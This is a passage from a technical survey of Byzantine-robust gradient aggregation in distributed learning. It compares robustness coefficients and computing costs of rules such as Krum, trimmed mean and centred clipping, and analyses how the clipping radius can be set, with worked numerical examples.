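| Rule | κ, constants ignored | Value at n = 20, f = 2 | Proven upper bound, with constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| One-mean clustering | f/(n − 2f) · (1 + f/(n − 2f)) | 0.14 | 0.84 |
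| Krum | 1 + f/(n − 2f) | 1.13 | 6.75 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.27 | 5.06 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n − 2f))² | 1.27 | 5.06 |
| Lower bound for any rule | f/(n − 2f) | 0.125 | – |

Recent work such as *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) still uses the lower bound in the last row as the benchmark. The trimmed mean and one-mean clustering match it up to a constant factor as long as f is clearly below n/2. The other rules exceed it by a factor that grows as attackers become rarer.

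Krum and the geometric median rank in opposite orders in the third and fourth columns, so the table doesn't show which is better. Allouah and colleagues call their analysis tight, by which they mean tight in order of magnitude. Bareilles and colleagues examined the constants in 2026 and found them loose. Their new upper bound for Krum in this setting is 6.56, slightly below 6.75, and their lower bound is 1. They obtain the lower bound from a rescaled version of the ±1 example.

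They also gave the first guarantee for MultiKrum, which averages the vectors with the best Krum scores and which practitioners often prefer to Krum. When it averages n − f vectors, its κ is between 0.5 and 2.6 for 20 workers and two attackers, which is clearly better than Krum's. But as attackers become rarer, the upper bound approaches 1 while the lower bound falls to zero, so these results don't establish whether MultiKrum reaches the order f/n.

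κ describes only a rule's worst case, so a rule with a small κ is not necessarily the best choice against every attack. Yi and colleagues illustrate this with eleven vectors, four of them from attackers. In what they call a sneak attack, the attackers place biased vectors inside the cloud of honest vectors, and in a siege attack they place them around it. The two cases look identical without labels showing which vectors come from attackers. A rule that favours the inner vectors does better than the plain average against a siege attack but worse against a sneak attack.

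The server therefore prepares one candidate model from the inner vectors and one from the outer vectors, and lets the workers choose between them. Each worker votes for the candidate with the lower loss on fresh data. The server offers only two candidates because, with three or more, honest workers could split their votes and a hostile minority might win.

### Computing costs

Rules that compare whole vectors need a lot of computation when there are many workers. Allouah et al. and Yi et al. give the following orders of magnitude for the computation in one round.

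| Method | Order of the number of operations |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | nd |
| Trimmed mean | nd log n |
| Geometric median, to precision ε | nd + d/ε² |
| Krum, one-mean clustering, nearest-neighbour mixing | n²d |

Going from n to n² multiplies the work by 20 for 20 hospitals, which a server can usually handle, and by 1,000 for 1,000 phones. Adding nearest-neighbour mixing to a fast rule such as the median takes about as much computation as Krum. Bucketing adds only a shuffle and one pass over the vectors, and it leaves the base rule with fewer inputs. With groups of two, Krum compares half as many vectors, which takes about a quarter of the work.

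For all the methods in the table, computation time grows only in proportion to d. Some rules with strong guarantees take longer, such as spectral methods, which search for the directions in which the vectors vary most. These can take time proportional to d², which is a trillion for a model with a million parameters.

Others become impractical because they examine too many groups of workers. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) studies smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging, which averages the n − f gradients whose directions are most consistent. This rule also has a κ of order f/n, but the server has to check every group of n − f workers. There are 190 such groups with two attackers among 20 workers, and about 17 trillion with ten among 100.

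## How does centred clipping work, and does it adapt?

Centred clipping takes any worker's vector that lies farther than the clipping radius τ from a chosen centre, pulls it back to that distance, and then averages all the vectors. The rule meets the 2021 bound cδρ² if the server sets τ in proportion to the honest workers' disagreement. With a fixed τ the rule does not adapt, because attackers can shift the result by about δτ even when all honest workers agree.

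### One round, step by step

Each round starts from a centre z₀, which is the server's rough guess at the honest average. In the default version by Karimireddy and colleagues, this is the previous round's output. The server subtracts z₀ from every vector, shortens any difference longer than τ to length τ without changing its direction, averages the n differences, and adds that average to the centre:

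z₁ = z₀ + (1/n) · Σ (vᵢ − z₀) · min(1, τ/‖vᵢ − z₀‖), summed over all n workers

The server can repeat the procedure with z₁ as the new centre, but a single pass is the default.

This example uses the ten workers from the first section, whose eight honest values average 10. The last round's output was 9, the radius is 4, and both attackers send 1,000.

| | Eight honest workers | Two attackers |
|---|---|---|
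| Value sent | 6, 7, 8, 9, 11, 12, 13, 14 | 1,000, 1,000 |
| Difference from the centre | −3, −2, −1, 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 991, 991 |
| Difference after clipping | −3, −2, −1, 0, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 4, 4 |

The clipped differences add up to 15, so their average is 1.5 and the rule returns 10.5. The result would be the same if the attackers had sent a million. Clipping also reduced the contribution of the honest worker that sent 14, because 14 is 5 away from the centre.

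A worker's clipped difference depends only on its own vector, the centre and the radius, so the server can process vectors one at a time as they arrive, whereas Krum and the medians require comparing them with one another. One pass of centred clipping takes on the order of nd operations, as does the coordinate-wise median.

This convenience requires information from outside the round. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* calls the centre and the radius "side information" and proves that no robust rule can split its work among the vectors in this way without side information. It also introduces a related rule, the centred truncated mean, whose constant c worsens as the side information becomes looser relative to ρ².

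### Three errors and the radius that balances them

In their proof, Karimireddy and colleagues measure the error from μ, the expected value that the honest vectors share, and divide it into three parts. Let s² be the expected squared distance from the centre to an honest vector. This distance depends on how spread out the honest vectors are and how far the centre is from μ.

Clipping honest vectors introduces a bias. If an honest vector is at a distance t > τ, clipping shortens it by t − τ, which is less than t²/τ. The expected shortening is therefore at most s²/τ, so the bias adds at most s⁴/τ² to the squared error. A larger radius τ reduces this contribution.

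Noise in the honest vectors causes some error even without clipping. Clipping vectors towards a common centre never moves two of them farther apart, so it cannot increase their variance. There are at least n/2 honest vectors, so their average has a variance of at most 2ρ²/n. If there is at least one attacker, then 1/n ≤ δ, so this part of the error is at most 2δρ², whatever the clipping radius.

The third part of the error comes from the attackers. Each attacker contributes a difference no longer than τ, and attackers make up a share δ of the average, so together they can move the result by at most δτ. This contributes at most δ²τ² to the squared error, and a larger radius increases it.

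The choice of τ therefore weighs bias against pull. The table leaves out the proof's constants and assumes s = 1 and 1% attackers.

| Radius τ | Squared clipping bias, at most | Squared pull of the attackers, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The product of the two parts is always δ²s⁴, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This happens at τ = s/√δ, where each part is δs². If the centre is about as close to μ as a typical honest vector is, s² is of order ρ², so the squared error is of order δρ², as the 2021 definition requires.

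The best radius is larger than the typical honest distance because the definition limits only the expected squared distance. A few honest vectors can therefore be as long as ρ/√δ, as in the lower-bound example, and clipping at a radius of that order leaves them mostly unchanged.

### The theorem and the radius it requires

Let B₀² be a known bound on the expected squared distance between the centre z₀ and μ. With the proof's constants, the radius is

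τ² = 4(1 − δ)(4ρ² + 4B₀²/3) / (√3·δ)

For δ ≤ 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after l passes the output z_l satisfies

E‖z_l − v̄‖² ≤ (9.7δ)ˡ · 3 · E‖z₀ − v̄‖² + 4000δρ²

The first term is the remaining initial error, which shrinks with every pass. Each pass cuts it to about a tenth with 1% attackers, but by only 3% with 10% attackers. The second term is cδρ² from the agnostic bound, with c = 4000.

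That constant is too large for the bound to be useful numerically. With four attackers among 40 workers, the bound on the squared error is 400ρ², compared with 2.5ρ² for the plain geometric median in the previous section. The new bound drops below the geometric median's limiting value of 2ρ² only when fewer than one worker in 2,000 is an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants.

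Most of the 4000 comes from having to find a good centre. Given a centre that is independent of the honest vectors, one pass brings the squared distance from μ down to at most

8δB₀² + 22δρ²

which is 30δρ² if B₀² = ρ². After a pass, however, the new centre depends on the vectors, and the noise argument fails if the server uses the same vectors again. The proof then has to allow a noise term of ρ² instead of 2δρ², and repeated passes are certain only to bring the centre to within a squared distance of about 154ρ².

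To restore independence, the theorem's version of the rule splits the workers at random, using two thirds to find a centre and the remaining third for one final pass. In the worst case all the attackers are in the smaller group, where their share is 3δ. Replacing δ with 3δ in the term 8δB₀² and setting B₀² to 154ρ² gives about 3,700δρ².

Karimireddy and colleagues call the split a technicality and expect the simpler version without it to have a similar guarantee. In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2022), Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues note that one can derive such a guarantee by also bounding the fourth power of the distance between honest vectors, which limits how often they are very far apart.

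The printed radius also appears to contain an error. Minimising the sum of the clipping and attacker terms in the proof gives √3/2 where the formula has 4/√3, so the radius should be divided by about 1.6. The constants 8 and 22 correspond to the shorter radius. With the printed radius, the same argument guarantees convergence of repeated passes only up to about 7% attackers, not 10%. The correction doesn't change how τ depends on ρ² and δ.

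The theorem also assumes that all honest vectors come from the same distribution, so it doesn't cover heterogeneous data. Karimireddy and colleagues nevertheless cite it in their 2022 paper to explain why the rule does well on such data. This extension looks sound, since the steps above rely on independence and bounds on distances, not on identical distributions.

### What the server would have to know

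The server needs δ, ρ² and B₀² to compute the radius. If B₀ = ρ, the formula gives a radius of about 10.5ρ with 10% attackers and 35ρ with 1%. As δ approaches zero, τ grows without limit and the rule becomes the plain average, as it should when nobody attacks.

In 2022, Karimireddy and colleagues described the rule as not agnostic because it needs ρ². A poor starting point is a further difficulty because the proof then prescribes many passes, 100·log(3B₀²/(δρ²)) in total. For B₀² = 100ρ² and 10% attackers, that is about 800 passes, and the server again needs ρ² to calculate this number.

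In their 2022 experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues used a rule of thumb,

τ = 10/(1 − β)

where β sets how much weight each worker gives to past gradients when it averages them over rounds. For β = 0.9 the radius is 100. It is the same in the first round and the last, however much the honest spread has changed.

They still recommend centred clipping for practical use, with the geometric median and bucketing as an alternative when a suitable radius is hard to find. In their 2021 tests, accuracy was stable for radii from 0.1 to 1,000, so a poor radius does not always visibly reduce accuracy, though the worst-case guarantee is much more sensitive to the radius.

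### What attackers can do with a fixed radius

Suppose the radius is long enough to leave every honest vector unchanged. The honest workers then contribute (1 − δ)(v̄ − z₀) to the average difference. The attackers contribute δa, where a is the average of their clipped differences and has a length of at most τ. Adding both to z₀ gives

z₁ − v̄ = δ(z₀ − v̄) + δa

Even with a perfect centre, z₀ = v̄, attackers can therefore move the output δτ from the honest average by sending vectors that lie at least τ from the centre, all in the same direction. Gorbunov and colleagues state the same limit in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, where b attackers among n workers can shift the output by at most τb/n in any direction.

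The honest spread does not appear in this limit. Suppose a server computes τ correctly at the start of training, with ρ = 1, B₀ = 1 and 10% attackers, and then keeps it. The attackers can shift the result by 1.05. If ρ later falls to 0.01, they can still shift it by 1.05, more than a hundred times ρ.

The same thing happens in the worked example. If the honest workers send 9.6 to 10.4 instead of 6 to 14 and the centre and radius stay at 9 and 4, centred clipping returns 10.6. Its error rises from 0.5 to 0.6 although the honest workers agree ten times more closely, because the server no longer clips the largest honest value. The median's error for the narrower range was at most 0.15.

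In the counterexample by Xu and colleagues from the second section, eight honest workers send 0 and two attackers send 0.5. Centred clipping with a radius of 1 then gives 0.1 instead of 0. A second pass also gives 0.1, because the eight honest differences of −0.1 and the two attacker differences of 0.4 add up to zero.

The attackers in this example are gentler than they need to be. If they send any value far above 1, the first pass returns 0.2, the second 0.24 and the third 0.248. The limit is 0.25, where the eight honest workers' pull of 0.25 each balances the attackers' pull of 1 each. In general, an error e that no longer changes satisfies e = δ(e + τ), so repeated passes settle at up to

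e = δτ/(1 − δ)

Extra passes therefore make the result slightly worse here. Using each round's output as the next centre has the same effect over several rounds if the honest vectors don't change.

The failure also occurs when the honest workers don't agree perfectly. If their values have a variance of 0.0001 around 0, an error of 0.1 gives a squared error of 0.01, which is 100 times the variance. With a variance of 0.000001, the ratio is 10,000.

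A very small fixed radius reduces the attackers' pull, but it also slows the output, because each pass can move it at most τ from the centre. Suppose the centre is 0, the radius is 1, and the eight honest workers now all send 100. If the two attackers pull the other way, each pass moves the output by only (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6, and the server needs more than 160 passes to get close to 100. With one pass per round, the output can lag far behind the honest gradients.

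### Between the mean and the geometric median

Gorbunov and colleagues point out in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* that the two extremes of τ give familiar rules. When the radius τ is infinite, the server shortens nothing, so the centre cancels out of the formula and the output is the plain average.

With a radius τ close to zero, the server shortens nearly every difference to length τ. All workers then have equal influence on the output, however far away they are, and the output stops moving where the shortened differences add up to zero. This point is the geometric median, because the sum of the distances to the workers is smallest where the unit vectors towards them add up to zero. The server must repeat the procedure until the output settles, since a single pass with a tiny radius barely moves it from the starting centre.

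The ±1 example from the previous section shows what happens in between. Fifty honest workers send −1 and fifty send +1, so the honest average is 0. There is also one attacker. The server repeats the procedure until the output settles.

| Radius τ | Output if the attacker sends +1 | Output if the attacker sends a huge value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
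| 2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Infinite | 0.01 | No limit |

Centred clipping shares the median's weakness when the radius is short, in that one extra vote decides between two equal groups, and it shares the average's weakness when the radius is long. Here a radius of 1 or 2 avoids both weaknesses, but those values suit honest vectors that lie 1 away from their mean. If all the honest workers sent 0 instead, the outputs in the last column would not change for any radius of 2 or more.

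### Centred clipping as Huber-loss aggregation

The Huber loss, from classical statistics, is a compromise between the squared distances behind the plain average and the unsquared ones behind the geometric median. It is quadratic for short distances and linear for long ones. At a distance t it equals

φ(t) = t²/2 if t ≤ τ, and τt − τ²/2 if t > τ

The slope of φ is t up to the radius and τ beyond it, which is the length of a clipped difference. One pass of centred clipping is therefore a gradient-descent step, with a step size of 1, on the average Huber loss. If the server keeps τ constant and repeats the pass until the output settles, it reaches the point that minimises this loss. The default is a single pass, so the output still depends on the centre.

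Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, prove the equivalence and give both methods a guarantee that holds for every input. Its robustness coefficient is

κ = 4δ/(1 − 2√(δ(1 − δ)))

which is finite for any attacker fraction below one half. The 2021 theorem stopped at 10% attackers and left the true breakdown point open. With 10% attackers the new coefficient is 1, compared with a proven bound of 0.84 for the trimmed mean. With 1% attackers it is 0.050, slightly better than the trimmed mean's 0.062.

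This guarantee doesn't contradict the counterexample, because the radius in it is not fixed. In each pass it is

τ² = ((1 − δ)/δ) · (squared distance from the centre to v̄ + honest variance)

Like the 2021 formula, this requires knowing the attacker fraction, the centre's error and the honest workers' disagreement. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* gives a smaller coefficient for a Huber rule, 2f/(n − 3f), which is 0.29 with 10% attackers. This result applies only when fewer than a third of the workers are attackers. The threshold used to obtain it also depends on the honest workers' variance, which the server cannot compute directly.

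Wang and colleagues also find a bias that remains when the radius is set by their formula. In one example, the honest vectors all lie at a distance G from their mean, half on one side and half on the other. The server starts from the true mean with a radius of τ = G·√((1 − δ)/δ), which is large enough that no honest vector is clipped. If the attackers all send distant vectors in the same direction, the first pass moves the output away from the true mean by δτ = G·√(δ(1 − δ)). With 10% attackers, this is 0.3G.

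They derive a general formula for where repeated passes settle. Let Δ be the length of the average unit vector from the output towards the attackers. It is 1 when all attackers pull in the same direction and 0 when their pulls cancel. If no honest vector lies beyond the radius, the honest pull (1 − δ)e must balance the attackers' pull δτΔ, where e is the error. Inserting the formula for τ gives

e² = δΔ²/(1 − (1 + Δ²)δ) · honest variance

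The error thus grows with heterogeneity and the attacker fraction. For Δ = 1, the factor in front of the variance is δ/(1 − 2δ), or f/(n − 2f), which is the lower bound on κ for every aggregation rule. The bias is therefore no larger than the error that any rule must have on some input, although Wang and colleagues treat it as a defect of centred clipping. The bias also shrinks with the honest variance, unlike the error from a fixed radius.

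The bias shows that centred clipping fails to discard even obvious outliers. In a two-dimensional example, Wang and colleagues place ten honest vectors around (0, 0) and nine hostile ones around (10, 10). The Huber rule drifts towards the hostile group even when it starts from the honest average, because each clipped vector still exerts the maximum pull, τ. Their alternative, the truncated-quadratic loss, is constant beyond the radius, so vectors outside it exert no pull. In the same example, its output settles close to the honest average.

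Attackers can respond by moving just inside the radius, where a vector pulls with a force of nearly τ under either loss. The guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove for their alternative has the same κ as the one for centred clipping. Its radius also follows the same formula, so in practice they have to estimate the honest variance from the vectors the server receives, including the attackers'.

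## Can the clipping radius be set automatically?

A server can compute a clipping radius from the vectors it receives if the operator supplies an upper limit on the number of attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues called a self-adjusting radius "an important open question" in 2022, and a 2026 result largely answers it. Most other attempts still require tuning a constant or use clipping for a different purpose.

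A good radius must shrink to zero once the honest vectors coincide and the centre has reached them, or attackers can still shift the result by up to δτ. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) proves that one pass with any fixed non-zero radius can fail to return a value that most workers share. Attackers must also not be able to raise or lower the radius at will, which is difficult to ensure because the server cannot tell their vectors from honest ones.

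### Radii chosen before training

Karimireddy and colleagues set the radius with a rule of thumb, τ = 10/(1 − β), where β is the momentum weight. The factor 1/(1 − β) corrects for scale. If a worker adds up its past gradients without normalising them, a constant gradient g builds up to g/(1 − β), which is 10g at β = 0.9. The 10 in the rule has no similar justification, and no theorem covers the rule. Because the radius depends only on β, attackers cannot influence it, but it also never shrinks.

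Zhao, Yu and Wan (2024), in *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning*, derive a threshold from the amount of data instead. The server returns the point that minimises the total Huber loss, with a threshold T in place of τ. Suppose each worker holds r records, there are N records in total, the model has d parameters, and the guarantee may fail with probability p. The threshold must then satisfy

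C₁ · √((d/r) · ln(N/p)) ≤ T ≤ C₂ · √((d/r) · ln(N/p))

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The attacker fraction does not appear, so Zhao and colleagues call their method "ε-agnostic", ε being their symbol for that fraction.

They can leave it out because they assume more about honest gradients. The 2021 radius, of order ρ/√δ, had to leave room for a few very long honest vectors, whereas Zhao and colleagues assume that such vectors are exponentially rare. Nearly all honest vectors then lie within a distance of order √(d/r) of the true gradient, up to the logarithm, and a threshold at that distance is long enough whatever δ is. When all records come from the same distribution, the error in the gradient is at most of order

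(δ/√(r(1 − 2δ)) + 1/√N) · √(d · ln(N/p))

The attackers' part of the squared error is therefore proportional to δ² when δ is small.

However, the constants depend on how noisy the gradient of a single record is. The method requires no information about the attackers, but it does require information about how spread out the honest gradients are. The 2022 definition requires the reverse. T halves when each worker has four times as many records, but it stays the same if the honest gradients move closer together during training. In their experiments, Zhao and colleagues set T to 1 for a linear regression and 0.2 for handwritten digits.

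When workers have different amounts of data, worker i's threshold can be set to Tᵢ = T₀ + M/√rᵢ, where rᵢ is its number of records and M is proportional to the noise. Workers with more records get a lower threshold because their gradients should be more accurate. They also get more weight, so a worker's maximum influence is proportional to rᵢTᵢ = rᵢT₀ + M√rᵢ. An attacker could increase its influence by claiming more records than it has, unless the server can check the count.

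### A worker's own vector as the centre

In decentralised training there is no server, and each worker combines its model with those of its neighbours in a network. An honest worker then has a centre that it can trust, namely its own vector. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, use it as follows. Worker i holds xᵢ, gives neighbour j the weight wᵢⱼ, and computes

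xᵢ′ = Σ wᵢⱼ · (xᵢ + clip(xⱼ − xᵢ, τᵢ)), summed over itself and its neighbours

where clip(z, τ) shortens z to length τ if it is longer. The weights add up to 1.

With a suitable radius and a fully connected network, He and colleagues prove an error of the optimal order δρ². According to Yang and Ghaderi (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Remove-then-Clip Aggregation*, that radius is

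τᵢ² = (1/δᵢ) · Σ wᵢⱼ · E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the honest workers j

where δᵢ is the attackers' total weight around worker i. A worker that could compute this sum would already know which neighbours to trust. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that this breaks the basic assumption of the problem, even though the radius is the only thing that requires the knowledge.

He and colleagues also give a version that a worker can compute. Starting with itself, worker i collects the closest vectors until their combined weight reaches 1 − δ_max, where δ_max is the largest attacker weight it allows for. The radius is then

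τᵢ² = Σ wᵢⱼ · ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the collected vectors

If all the honest vectors are equal, every collected distance is zero, so the radius is zero too. With equal weights, attackers cannot raise the radius above the value that the honest workers alone would give, because an attacker enters the sum only by being closer than an honest worker. But attackers can lower it. In the ten-worker example, with honest values from 6 to 14, suppose the worker that holds 9 gives everyone a weight of 0.1 and allows for two attackers. Its radius is 2.6 if the attackers are far away. If they copy its value, the radius falls to 1.6, and the worker clips more honest differences.

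He and colleagues describe the practical radius as a bit smaller than the theoretical one. It lacks the factor 1/√δ in Yang and Ghaderi's formula, so it is 2.6 instead of 5.8 in this example, and would be a tenth as long as the theoretical radius with 1% attackers. The missing factor keeps the clipping bias small. Without it, the same proof method gives a bound on the squared error proportional to ρ² instead of δρ², so the practical version adapts to the spread but is not guaranteed to improve as attackers become rarer. He and colleagues still recommend it because it did well in all their tests. Fixed radii from 0.1 to 10 also gave similar accuracy in those tests.

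Yang and Ghaderi restore the factor. In their remove-then-clip rule, a worker first discards the most distant neighbours, up to a combined weight of δ_max, and then clips the rest with

τᵢ² = (1/δ_max) · Σ wᵢⱼ · E‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the remaining vectors

They prove that the squared error is at most 10δ_max times the largest expected squared distance to an honest neighbour. With the inaccessible radius, the bound is 4δᵢ times a weighted sum of those squared distances. The new bound contains the largest distance because an attacker that stays closer than an honest neighbour can make the worker discard that neighbour instead. In the example, attackers that copy the value 9 cause the worker to drop 13 and 14. The worker ends up at 8.9, whereas the honest values alone would have taken it to 9.8.

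The radius again falls to zero when the honest workers agree, since the removal eliminates every attacker that sends something else. The printed formula contains expected distances, so in practice a worker has to substitute the distances it observes. Clipping then often has little effect. If all weights are equal and the worker allows for one attacker, τᵢ² is the sum of all the remaining squared distances. No single distance can exceed that radius, so only the removal has any effect.

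The rule also needs δ_max. If the operator does not know it, Yang and Ghaderi suggest starting with a small value and raising it whenever training fails to converge or gives poor accuracy. This procedure requires a trustworthy measure of accuracy, and their theorem does not cover it.

Another clipping rule, CS₊, has a better guarantee and does not require knowing who is honest. In *Unified Breakdown Analysis for Byzantine Robust Gossip*, Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2024) bound its squared error by 2b · Σ wᵢⱼ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², where the sum is over honest neighbours and b is a limit on the attackers' weight. For the same attacker weight, this is half the bound for ClippedGossip with the inaccessible radius. A server can also simulate one CS₊ step for every worker before it aggregates. The same researchers show in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that this gives a factor of 4f/(n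 − f), compared with 8f/(n − f) for nearest-neighbour mixing.

### Clipping by length before another rule

A server has no honest vector of its own to use as a centre. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, measure all lengths from zero instead. Their method, adaptive robust clipping, sorts the vectors by length and shortens the longest

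k = ⌊2(f/n)(n − f)⌋

of them to the length of the next one. It then passes all n vectors to a robust rule such as the trimmed mean. The only input is f, and for ten workers with two attackers, k is 3.

A length limit C fixed in advance would ruin the rule that follows. If all the honest workers send the same vector and it is twice as long as C, the server halves it, and even a perfect rule then returns the wrong answer although the honest variance is zero. Allouah and colleagues prove that no rule keeps a finite robustness coefficient κ after such clipping. With adaptive robust clipping, the coefficient rises only from κ to at most

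κ + 2f/(n − 2f)

No rule has a κ below f/(n − 2f), so the new value is at most three times the original. For the trimmed mean with 20 workers and two attackers, the proven bound rises from 0.84 to 1.09.

When the honest vectors coincide, the limit equals their common length, so the server leaves them unchanged. The limit is then zero only if the shared vector is zero, which is harmless because the next rule finds the majority. Attackers cannot raise the limit above the length of the longest honest vector, because k is at least f and so the k + 1 longest vectors include an honest one. They can lower it to the length of the (k + 1)th longest honest vector by sending short vectors.

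Both effects appear in the ten-worker example with honest values from 6 to 14, whose average is 10.

| Attackers send | Length limit | Trimmed mean alone | Trimmed mean after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13 | 11.17 | 11.00 |
| 0 | 11 | 8.83 | 8.67 |

Clipping reduces the error slightly when the attackers send long vectors and increases it slightly when they send short ones. The limit depends on the length of the honest vectors, not on how much they disagree. If the honest values run from 9.6 to 10.4 and the attackers send 1,000, the limit is 10.3, although the honest values differ by at most 0.8.

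The method therefore cannot replace a robust rule. If eight honest workers send 10 and two attackers send −10, all lengths are equal, so clipping changes nothing and the plain average is 6 instead of 10. But clipping does ensure that no attacker's vector passed to the robust rule is longer than the longest honest one. Allouah and colleagues use this to improve the training guarantee when the honest gradients are bounded at the start.

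*Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning* (2025) shortens every update that exceeds a bound to the length of the shortest of all n updates. A single attacker could therefore send an update close to zero and reduce every update above the bound to almost nothing.

### Radii taken from earlier rounds

Some systems let only a random sample of workers take part in each round. If attackers happen to form a majority of the sample, no aggregation rule can protect the model. Byz-VR-MARINA-PP, a method from *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (2023), limits the damage in such rounds. Malinovskii (2026) also presents the method in *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization*.

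In most rounds the workers send the change in their gradient since the previous round, often in compressed form. If a worker's loss is smooth with constant L, moving the model from xₜ to xₜ₊₁ changes its gradient by at most L‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖. The server knows how far it moved the model, so it clips every reported change at

τ = λ‖xₜ₊₁ − xₜ‖

and adds the aggregated change to its previous gradient estimate. If λ is at least L, with an allowance for noise and compression, honest changes pass unclipped while hostile ones are limited even when attackers are in the majority. The proof shows that training still converges, and its constants contain the largest smoothness constant of the individual losses.

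This radius goes to zero when the model stops moving, whether or not the honest workers agree. While the model is still moving, the robust rule applied after clipping has to exploit any agreement among them. Attackers can influence the radius indirectly, because the length of a step is the step size γ times the length of the last gradient estimate. If the rule never returns a vector longer than its longest input, one bad round can lengthen the estimate by a factor of at most 1 + λγ. When λγ = 0.1, that is an increase of at most 10%, but ten bad rounds in a row could multiply the length by 2.6.

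Someone still has to choose λ. In experiments that included this method, *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) searched over the values 1, 10 and 100.

Another approach, used in *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023), is to set the radius to the median length of all updates received so far, which requires no tuning. As long as attackers sent fewer than half of those updates, they cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths. But the median lags behind when honest updates become shorter. If their length falls by 5% per round, the median is about 13 times the current length after 100 rounds, and that ratio keeps growing.

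### A computable radius for centred clipping

*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* comes closest to answering the 2022 question. In each pass, the server measures the distance dᵢ from the current centre y to every vector and sets τ to the 2f-th largest of these distances. It then computes

y′ = y + (1/(n − f)) · Σ (vᵢ − y) · min(1, τ/dᵢ), summed over all n workers

The Huber rule from the previous section, with the coefficient 2f/(n − 3f), takes f and a starting centre as inputs. Its threshold depends on the honest variance only through the measured distances, so the server does not have to know the variance.

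The proof shows why the rank 2f works. One pass misses the honest average for two reasons: the server shortens some honest differences, and the attackers add up to f differences of length τ. The error is therefore at most

(1/(n − f)) · [Σ (dᵢ − τ) + fτ]

where the sum runs over the honest workers among the 2f farthest. There are at least f of them, so the −τ terms cancel the attackers' fτ, and what remains is at most the sum of those workers' distances. It has at most 2f terms. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, with v̄ as the honest average,

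‖y′ − v̄‖² ≤ ν₀ · (‖y − v̄‖² + honest variance), where ν₀ = 2f/(n − f)

If fewer than a third of the workers are attackers, ν₀ is below 1. Repeated passes then shrink the starting error geometrically, and the coefficient of the honest variance approaches ν₀/(1 − ν₀) = 2f/(n − 3f).

Attackers have little control over the radius because it always lies between the 2f-th and the f-th largest honest distance from the centre. When the honest vectors are identical, the radius equals their distance from the centre, so it falls to zero as the centre approaches them. In the counterexample by Xu and colleagues, the centre and all honest vectors are at 0, so the radius is zero from the start and the rule returns exactly 0.

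The next table uses the earlier example of ten workers to compare a fixed radius with the computed one, after enough passes for the output to settle. The starting centre is 9, both attackers send 1,000, and the honest average is 10 in both columns.

| Radius | Honest values from 6 to 14 | Honest values from 9.6 to 10.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 | 11.17 | 11.00 |
| Distance to the fourth-farthest vector | 11.17 | 10.12 |

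The computed radius ends at 4.2 in the first case and 0.42 in the second, and the error shrinks tenfold with it.

The published guarantee still includes the starting error, and the number of passes needed to make that error negligible depends on the unknown distance from the starting point to the honest average. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) avoids this difficulty in its analysis of one-pass centred clipping by assuming that the square of this distance is at most the honest variance.

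A server can get a good starting centre from a rule that has no radius, such as the coordinate-wise median, because the inequality for one pass holds for any centre, even one computed from the same vectors. With 20 workers and two attackers, the median's proven coefficient is 5.06. One pass lowers this bound to 1.35, a second to 0.52 and a third to 0.34, close to the limit of 0.29. After one pass the coefficient is of order f/n, so the combination meets the agnostic definition. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* does not state this result, but it follows from the inequality.

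The guarantee is weaker if the server instead keeps the default of one clipping pass starting from the previous round's output. The starting error then includes how far the honest average has moved since that round, so it can be positive even when the honest workers agree perfectly.

To compute the radius, the server needs the 2f-th largest distance, so it must wait for all the vectors and can no longer process them as they arrive. *Robustifying Asynchronous SGD via Soft Throttling* (September 2026) therefore still takes the centre and radius as given for asynchronous training, where workers report at different times. Its centred truncated mean has constant c = 10K, where K is the factor by which the squared scale supplied to the rule may exceed ρ².

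## Why do honest gradients come to agree during training?

An adaptive rule becomes more accurate during training only if the honest workers' vectors move closer together. This can happen in two ways. A model with enough parameters can fit every honest worker's data at once, so all the honest gradients shrink to zero at the same point. Workers can also average their own gradients over several rounds, which removes most of the noise from small batches. Neither helps when the workers' data contradict one another.

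### Two workers and one parameter

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single parameter x, and two honest workers hold one record each. Worker 1 has input 1 and target 3, and worker 2 has input 2 and target 6. With a loss of half the squared prediction error, their gradients are

∇L₁(x) = x − 3 and ∇L₂(x) = 2(2x − 6) = 4(x − 3)

Both gradients are zero at x = 3. This point is a shared minimum, a setting of the model at which every honest worker's own gradient is zero.

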